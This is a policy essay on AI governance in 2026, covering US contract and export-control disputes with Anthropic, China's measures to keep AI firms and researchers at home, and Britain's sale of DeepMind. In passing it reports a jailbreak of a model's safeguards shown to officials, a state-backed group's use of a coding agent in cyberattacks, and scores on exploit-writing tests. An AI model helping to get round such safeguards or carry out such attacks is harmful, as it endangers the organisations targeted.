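Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The administration accepted both limits when it awarded Anthropic the contract, as Brianna Rosen of Oxford explains in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the Pentagon told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused the clause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a further offer on 26 February, a day before the government's deadline, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Rejects Latest Pentagon Offer, Escalating AI Feud* (2026).

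On 4 March the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it was a supply-chain risk to national security under 10 USC §3252, a statute on foreign threats to the integrity of defence systems. The government had previously used the statute against suppliers tied to adversaries, such as China's Huawei, but never against an American company. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products, although the military was reportedly relying heavily on Claude in the war with Iran.

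Rosen points out that the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract or invited new bids. Either step would have let it buy a model on the terms it wanted. The designation had wider effects because allied forces also use Anthropic's models in shared systems. Britain's defence ministry, for example, gets them through the software company Palantir.

The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI at about the same time. OpenAI accepted the "lawful purposes" wording but reportedly obtained restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. If those reports are right, the Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier insisting on setting the limits, and less to the limits. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets of terms closely.

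The United States could risk this quarrel because it has several frontier developers. A government with a single national champion, a company it favours so that it stays and grows at home, would have had no domestic replacement.

Anthropic contested the designation, and the administration was still defending it in federal court in August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The commercial damage appears limited, since Anthropic's annualised revenue rose more than sevenfold between November 2025 and August 2026.

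### The diffusion framework

Export controls gave the government more power over developers than contracts did. Until 2025, it had applied them to AI mainly by restricting chip exports, especially to China. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies at the top, China and Russia at the bottom, and most of the world in between. The rule capped the number of advanced chips that countries in the middle tier could buy.

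The framework also brought model weights, the learned parameters of a model, under export control for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that California adopted later that year. By Epoch AI's estimate, the rule would not have covered OpenAI's GPT-5. The rule applied only to copies of the weights, so a company in a middle-tier country such as India could still have used an American model over the internet while the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

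The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the change as a policy of not enforcing the rule, which had the same effect for exporters. Anthropic's newest models were under no export restriction when the company released them a year later.

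### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave it first to selected organisations so they could repair their systems. The White House drafted an order that would have given the government access to such models 90 days before release. Trump backed away from it in May. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days and explicitly stated that it created no mandatory licence.

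Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which was only days old. The requirement covered users abroad, foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

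The government lifted the export controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

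### Whether using a model counts as an export

American export law covers goods and also "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but a letter that covered every foreigner in the world was new.

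Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. This second provision is an odd basis for the order, which also applied to civilians from other countries, such as Canada.

The harder problem is to identify what Anthropic would be exporting. Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possible answers, with very different consequences:

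| What the government might control | Who would need a licence to receive it | Fit with existing law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Anthropic's foreign employees and anyone abroad who gets a copy | Closest, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who obtain those answers | Arguable, if an answer is necessary to make or use a controlled item |
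| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, since the user never receives the model |

Lutnick's letter extended to remote use. But the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown says industry has relied widely on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that members thought the department did not already have that power.

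Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out a possible counterargument for the department. Rivals can use a model's answers for distillation, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. The essay replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations still exclude that version from deemed exports. The comparison is sound as a reading of the rules but weaker as a description of the risk, because distillation is a well-tested shortcut and reconstructing source code is laborious. In any case, the government's public complaint about Fable concerned hacking rather than copying.

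Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. If so, the department's broad reading of its powers will stand without a judge having approved it.

### The review framework

The June order, Executive Order 14409, sets out a voluntary process for new models. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long a model can remain with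 those partners. A model could therefore stay off the open market well after the 30 days.

The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government testing in 2024, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since followed. The government's influence over release dates was new. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the administration's request. OpenAI said it did not believe this should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials cleared a general release on 8 July.

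Two think tanks, the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both describe the result as a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The label seems fair for those weeks, since OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's product off the market. It is harder to tell how the system has worked since then, because the detailed framework, which the administration finished in early August, has been kept secret. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing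 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, because a list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers. That reason does not apply to the deadlines, the rules for choosing partners or the right of appeal, which a foreign customer would need to know about before building a business on an American model.

### The security case

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the two models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim Minpyo's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model.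 According to Sacks, Anthropic refused and officials turned to export controls as a last resort.

The general danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks is well documented. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it within 18 months, at about £65 an attempt. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

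It is much less clear whether the particular jailbreak justified the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the method was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this had found a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before launch. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

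The government has published no technical evidence that would settle the matter. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, which would be odd if the danger were grave enough to justify a worldwide order. Hegseth's public celebration of the order added to suspicions that the Pentagon dispute had played a part. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so their concern extended beyond Anthropic. The order's withdrawal after 18 days is consistent with both accounts, since Anthropic may have strengthened its safeguards or officials may have concluded that they had overreacted.

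Nationality was also a poor way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that a cloud provider knows its customers mainly by their email address, IP address and registration details. A foreign intelligence officer could supply American details, so the rule kept the models from spies only because Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. The rule also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the models, though some of them might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

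### Testing the chokepoint argument

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares American control over frontier models with China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. The comparison draws on *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), in which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and deny others the use of it (the "chokepoint effect").

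To cut off foreign users, a state needs jurisdiction over a network's hub and domestic laws and agencies able to act on it. Farrell and Newman compare two cases. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions, and the United States and its European allies could together use it both to monitor others and to shut them out. The United States had jurisdiction over the main internet companies and could gather information from them, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off.

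The June episode easily meets the test of jurisdiction for frontier AI, because Washington needed only one letter to one company and no ally's consent. It also meets the institutional test in practice. Export law provided the power to exclude that was missing in the internet case, and Anthropic complied within seven hours despite its objections. The legal basis may be weak, but a company facing penalties is unlikely to wait for a court to rule on it.

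The argument also depends on the hub being hard to avoid, so it fits AI models less well. Farrell and Newman exclude markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. A bank can't leave SWIFT unless other banks leave too, but a company can switch to a different model the same day, whatever its competitors do. In June, foreign customers lost two models but kept the rest of Anthropic's range and everything from OpenAI and Google, so for most office work the loss was an inconvenience.

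The loss was more serious for cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared a month after the cut-off. On 41 recent flaws in a browser component, K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the full attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. Still, a defender without access to the best American models would probably miss flaws that others could find.

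The United States can therefore deny foreign users the models needed for the most demanding tasks, but only until a foreign developer reaches the same level of capability. Measured gaps suggest that this takes some months. Washington has not tried to cut foreigners off from every American developer at once, which would be far more severe because it would leave them with Chinese models and a few weaker ones from elsewhere.

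In June, the administration directed its demand at Anthropic and did not try to extract anything from another country, whereas Farrell and Newman's theory is about coercion between states. Foreign users and American customers lost access to the same models, though neither group was the target. A government that carries out such a threat also harms its own companies. The exemptions of 26 June suggest a less damaging method, in which officials approve users by name. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that this will lead to different versions of American models for different countries.

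The panopticon effect has attracted less attention. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Nothing in the June episode suggests that the government read any of this data. But a foreign ministry that uses such a model leaves 30 days of its questions with a company under American jurisdiction.

### The risk of losing customers

Critics of the directive argued that an unpredictable supplier loses business. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the abrupt removal of America's best models showed the thinking behind its export programme no longer mattered to decision-makers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the cut-off a consequence of "overreliance on certain models". In Europe, politicians as far apart politically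 as France's Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

Many of these governments already wanted alternatives. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* attributes this to concerns about supply and security and to an existing distrust of the United States, which the cut-off deepened. Private customers also have reason to seek alternatives. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growth could suffer shortly before their planned stock-market listings if companies hesitated to sign contracts with them.

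The early sales figures don't show such a loss, since OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew rapidly over the first eight months of 2026. Chinese models did gain ground on the OpenRouter marketplace in June, but Z.ai launched a strong and cheap model that month, so price and quality alone may explain the shift. Governments and large companies take years to change suppliers, so if the directive did lose America customers, most of the loss would still be to come.

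Rozenshtein, the Center for American Progress and Anthropic want Congress to define the government's power over dangerous models, with published standards and a fair process. They do not object to the power itself. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser are more sceptical, arguing in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, though domestic regulation could still make it safer. With such a statute, foreign customers could judge the risk of a cut-off before signing a contract, but they would still have no say in whether one happened. Some governments therefore want a developer under their own law, even if its models are worse.

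## China: keeping companies, researchers and technology at home

China already has several developers near the frontier under its own law, and in 2026 its government worked hard to keep them there. Officials made leading researchers ask permission before travelling abroad, ordered Meta to give up a start-up it had already bought, and drafted export controls on the largest Chinese models. Meanwhile, most Chinese developers were publishing their model weights for anyone to download.

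### How China came to have several developers

China's leading developers are private companies funded in different ways. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, earn money from retail, cloud services and advertising. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Z.ai was spun off from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and MiniMax raised $619 million by listing its shares in Hong Kong, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The developers' engineers are largely home-grown. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that much of China's best AI talent emerged after ChatGPT appeared, mostly at the technology giants and private start-ups.

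The state mainly made it cheaper to build and use models. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut power bills by up to half at cloud providers' data centres, which often run on Chinese chips. Luong adds that Beijing subsidises access to models because Chinese consumers are less willing than others to pay for software. State guidance funds also bought stakes in many AI companies. But the government does not appear to have chosen one laboratory and paid for its training runs.

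China has half a dozen serious developers, and their competition for users pushes prices down. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on an index from Artificial Analysis and cost $1.20 per million tokens, compared with $4.81 for GPT-5.2. The developers can also study each other's published models. DeepSeek's R1, for example, popularised large open models with a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small share of the parameters is used for each token. This design saves compute, which Chinese developers have particular reason to conserve.

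### What the American chip controls have done

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips. It applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower links, and a year later the department tightened the rule to cover them. In April 2025 the Trump administration also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply, but reversed that decision within a few months. In December Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200.

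Chinese training runs have stayed smaller than American ones. According to Luong, the largest American run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, while the largest Chinese run, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, used 1.5 × 10²⁵, a 33-fold difference. A year later the Chinese maximum had grown little. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates of about 2 × 10²⁵ for the largest Chinese runs, and reports that by 20 October no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶.

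Grok 4 is an extreme comparison, though. OpenAI's GPT-5 took only about 4.4 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max. If both sides' compute budgets grow 3.5-fold a year and Epoch AI's best guess about algorithmic progress is right, a 4.4-fold gap corresponds to a lag of five months and a 33-fold gap to a lag of 12 months. The measured average lag was seven months. Chinese developers are therefore roughly where their compute would put them if OpenAI is the yardstick, and the controls have probably delayed them by months rather than years.

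It is harder to say how much of the compute gap comes from the controls and how much from smaller budgets. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. A Bank of America estimate for China was much higher, at up to $98 billion. The controls can also reduce spending, since companies can't buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. But DeepSeek is backed by a hedge fund, and money may be more of a problem for start-ups without that backing.

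Developers have two main ways around the shortage. One is to buy Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend. Chinese chip makers hold 41% of the domestic market for AI accelerators, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. This market share is weak evidence of quality, because it would rise whenever American chips became unavailable, even if Huawei's were no better. The figure also doesn't separate chips for training from chips for inference.

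The other is to use data centres abroad. The American rules restricted sales of chips but not remote use of them, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy for a data centre in Beijing. The Chinese government evidently expects its companies to keep working abroad. Its draft export rules would give almost immediate approval to technology that a company sends to its own foreign data centres, or to a foreign factory that makes its chips.

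### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks such as booking a trip or sorting job applications. It relies on other developers' models, so its maker, Butterfly Effect, is not a frontier developer, but China's treatment of the company is the clearest case of a government reversing the loss of an AI company.

Butterfly Effect started in Beijing in 2022 and launched Manus in March 2025. That May, the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. The company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the move let its parent company re-incorporate there and avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. American rules therefore helped push the company out of China. On 29 December,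 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion.

From January 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which is the state planning agency, the commerce ministry and the antitrust authority reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the NDRC announced that the office responsible for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The NDRC gave no further public explanation.

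By then the deal had closed and Meta had put Manus's technology into some of its products. A person briefed on the thinking behind the order told the Financial Times that finished deals are hard to undo, and that the order was more of a warning to others and a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi Jinping and Trump. In fact the parties did undo it:

- By 12 June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, as Lee reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026).
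- In August Tencent and other original shareholders bought the company back from Meta, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). The plan reported in June had put the price at $2 billion.
- On 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again, under its founding team.

Beijing undid the sale of Manus, a Singaporean company, to Meta. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* says that the NDRC based its authority on where the technology had originated, and that the development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the purchase. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* cites media reports that the company had drastically cut its Chinese team and ended its operations in China. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Apart from any legal authority, Beijing had a more practical hold on the company, because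 two of its founders were in China and could not leave.

On 8 October Manus announced a funding round of more than $500 million led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026). Earlier press reports had put its valuation at $4 billion, twice Meta's price. Manus is also building a team to make products for the Chinese market. Although Beijing kept the company out of American ownership, it is still based in Singapore, where its two founders attended a product launch in September.

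### Controls on people and investment

The travel limits began as advice. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, and some engineers had to report their travel plans. By May 2026, according to The Straits Times, selected people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but seldom to private employees. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, not by rank alone. In September they extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

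These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list. The exit-ban rules that took effect on 15 September are public. They let the authorities stop citizens they judge a danger to industrial or technological security from leaving the country. According to RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, Kyodo reported that the rules also cover Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, and that it was unclear how officials would enforce them.

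American investors also now need Beijing's approval to invest in major AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, according to reports cited by IBTimes UK. Regulators were reportedly moving to limit "red chip" listings, where a Chinese business sells shares in Hong Kong through an offshore holding company. In June the government issued broad new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. It has also investigated whether other AI start-ups that moved abroad broke export law, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

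### The draft export list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. The firm still described the list as a draft two days after the comment period ended.

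The core technology of a large language model would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

Core technology includes the weights, the underlying source code and the methods that make training efficient. The parameter test matters most for now, since no released Chinese model has reached the compute threshold. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, and expects several other developers to pass that size with their next releases. A separate item would ban the export of models of any size trained on "core data", a category in Chinese law.

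In practice, the draft's strictness would depend on how the model reaches foreign users. The table applies the commerce ministry's answers on this point, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, to a model that would need a licence.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not a technology export |
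| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence, close to immediate |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| The developer hands unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

The American order of June 2026 extended even to foreigners who only used a model remotely. Beijing's draft focuses on who gets the technology and does not restrict these users, which suits a country still trying to win customers abroad.

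One part has been binding since 16 October. Companies must register before they export any listed technology, including when a foreign party takes over the owner of technology held in China. ChinaTalk regards this as turning the Manus case into a rule. Once the list is final, a similar sale would need an export licence, and moving to Singapore would not free a company from Chinese jurisdiction.

### Why developers give their weights away

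Publishing a model's weights is a cheap way for a Chinese start-up to become known. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received showed others how an open release helps to attract investors and staff. Open release also eases the chip shortage. A developer with too few chips struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model, but if the weights are public, foreign cloud companies can serve those users on their own chips.

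Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it too large for nearly all users to run themselves, so most have to rent access to it. Moonshot promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. A company in Europe could then use the model without sending any data to China, and neither government could take away a copy the company had already downloaded. But Moonshot could lose much of the revenue to whoever supplies the computing.

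Open release has won Chinese developers a large following. By March 2026 other people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Webster suggests that some of those users may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. But developers do not release models openly as a matter of principle, and in spring 2026 Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to publish theirs, so Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* concluded that Alibaba had made a business decision rather than followed an order.

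### Whether Beijing will restrict later releases

The government has sent mixed signals. In May, legal experts at a roundtable proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keeping them for domestic use. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Yet on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Some observers thought this settled the matter, but Webster notes that the speech also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

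Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban. Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor what they post, and a dissident would need millions of dollars of hardware to run the best models at full capacity. Cyberattacks on Chinese targets could more plausibly lead to one. The joint British and American assessment of K3 found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 scored 32% on a test of writing working exploits, compared with 24% for the best earlier open model. Beijing let Moonshot publish it anyway, perhaps because the leading closed models were still far better at this.

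The October draft suggests that limits will be selective. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, but give open releases a nearly automatic licence. Moonshot also released another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November, less than three weeks after registration became compulsory. Still, even a nearly automatic licence is one that officials could refuse. They are most likely to refuse it for a model with exceptional hacking skills, but future flagships will also need one, including the models of five to ten trillion parameters that Alibaba plans.

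### What China gains and what it gives up

The measures have improved retention, but only slightly so far. China recovered Manus from an American owner, and other founders will have noticed. "If you start in China, you stay in China," said Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba. But Manus did not train frontier models, and all the leading Chinese developers were still in China when the measures began, so the government has mostly guarded against departures that had not yet happened.

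Founders can also avoid the problem by never starting in China. The travel limits have a similar weakness because they apply only to people who are already important. A 25-year-old engineer who expects to end up on the list has a reason to emigrate first, and companies may find it harder to recruit people who value their freedom to travel. Any such loss would take years to appear.

Losing American investors should hurt start-ups more than Alibaba or ByteDance. Manus quickly replaced Meta's money, but it was famous and already had a product that sold abroad. Private investment in Chinese AI is small, so a young company without a famous product has few alternatives, and limits on offshore listings would leave it with fewer. State funds could fill the gap, but officials would then have more say over which developers survive. That could weaken competition among private firms, and China has several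 developers in large part because of that competition.

Foreign customers have lost almost nothing so far, because the draft exempts remote access and published weights. If Beijing closed off China's best models, businesses abroad would pay more for AI, and Chinese developers would lose their main advantage over better-funded American rivals.

Few other governments could copy the Manus order. It depended on Beijing's power to keep the founders in China and on investors such as Tencent, who were able to buy the company back for a reported $2 billion.

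## United Kingdom: after the sale of DeepMind

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, an independent London company at the forefront of AI research, for about £400 million. The British government made no formal statement about the sale. By 2026 ministers were much keener to intervene, putting public money into AI start-ups in the hope of keeping the next DeepMind British and trying to persuade Anthropic to expand in London.

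### What Google bought

DeepMind had almost no revenue in 2014, and its best-known work was software that learned to play Atari games. Its founders' plans required far more compute than the company could afford. The AI Now Institute notes in a history of British AI policy that DeepMind cited access to compute as a reason for selling. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the investor Ian Hogarth estimated that DeepMind would have had to raise nearly half a billion dollars over the next four years to do similar work alone. At the time, few investors put that much into a company without revenue.

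The laboratory stayed in London, but Alphabet owns the intellectual property and appoints the managers. For years Alphabet gave DeepMind unusual freedom. *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg column carried by ThePrint, compares the laboratory to a semi-autonomous republic. DeepMind later took charge of Alphabet's other AI work.

That arrangement ended in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. London's influence had rested largely on his wish, as a founder, to run the business from there. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory and its Gemini models day to day from California, where he moved within the past year (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). Hassabis remains in London as DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nobody pushed him out, according to people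 familiar with his thinking (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*).

Alphabet also decides who may use the technology. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use it, and several employees publicly said they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

### Hogarth's regret and Clegg's defence

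Hogarth thought Britain would be better off if DeepMind were still independent. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and even whether it should buy the company back. But he thought the founders had probably taken their best option. When he raised the question with Conservative MPs, they always cited British Leyland, a carmaker the state had rescued at great expense in the 1970s.

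Nick Clegg was deputy prime minister at the time of the sale. He told Dunn (2026), in *Nick Clegg is not sorry about the AI revolution*, that he had no regrets. He believed that DeepMind could get compute and capital fastest from the United States, and that its London headquarters kept its "intellectual capital" in Britain.

Clegg's argument about money is the stronger one. A ban alone would have left DeepMind without Google's funding, so the government would have had to supply the money or find someone who would. It could have afforded half a billion dollars, since it announced a £600 million AI plan in 2018, but that would have covered only the first four years. The cost of frontier models has multiplied since, and an independent DeepMind might have turned to American investors anyway.

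His point about intellectual capital looks weaker, because control of the laboratory moved to California less than four months after he made it. The researchers are still valuable to Britain, though. The AI Now Institute cites a 2023 calculation that Britain's share of citations among 100 leading AI papers falls from 7.2% to 1.9% when DeepMind is excluded. Some of DeepMind's researchers also leave to start companies in London.

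The financial loss is harder to measure. Alphabet was worth about $400 billion when it bought DeepMind and has gained roughly $4 trillion since. ThePrint's column supposes that DeepMind accounts for just 1% of Alphabet's present value, which would make it worth about $44 billion, or 80 times what Alphabet paid. But some of that value comes from the compute and customers that Google supplied.

### What today's screening law could have done

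No competition regulator examined the sale. A LessWrong post, *should we break up google deepmind*, explains that AI start-ups often have a high value but low revenue, and so escape merger rules based on turnover.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021, which sets no minimum turnover, closed that gap for security cases. A buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company doing specified work in certain sensitive fields, including AI, and a purchase completed without the required approval is void. Ministers can also call in other deals for review, usually for up to five years after completion. They can then clear a deal, attach conditions, block it or order the parties to undo it.

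If the National Security and Investment Act 2021 had been in force in 2014, ministers could have reviewed the sale of DeepMind, but they would have struggled to justify a ban. The Act allows them to intervene only to protect national security, not to keep jobs, profits or a future national champion in Britain. They would have had to argue that it endangered the country to sell a company known for AI that played Atari games to a business from the United States, Britain's closest ally. The case would be stronger for a similar company today, because officials now treat advanced AI as a security matter. Ministers cannot use the Act to reverse the DeepMind sale, because it does not cover deals completed before November 2020.

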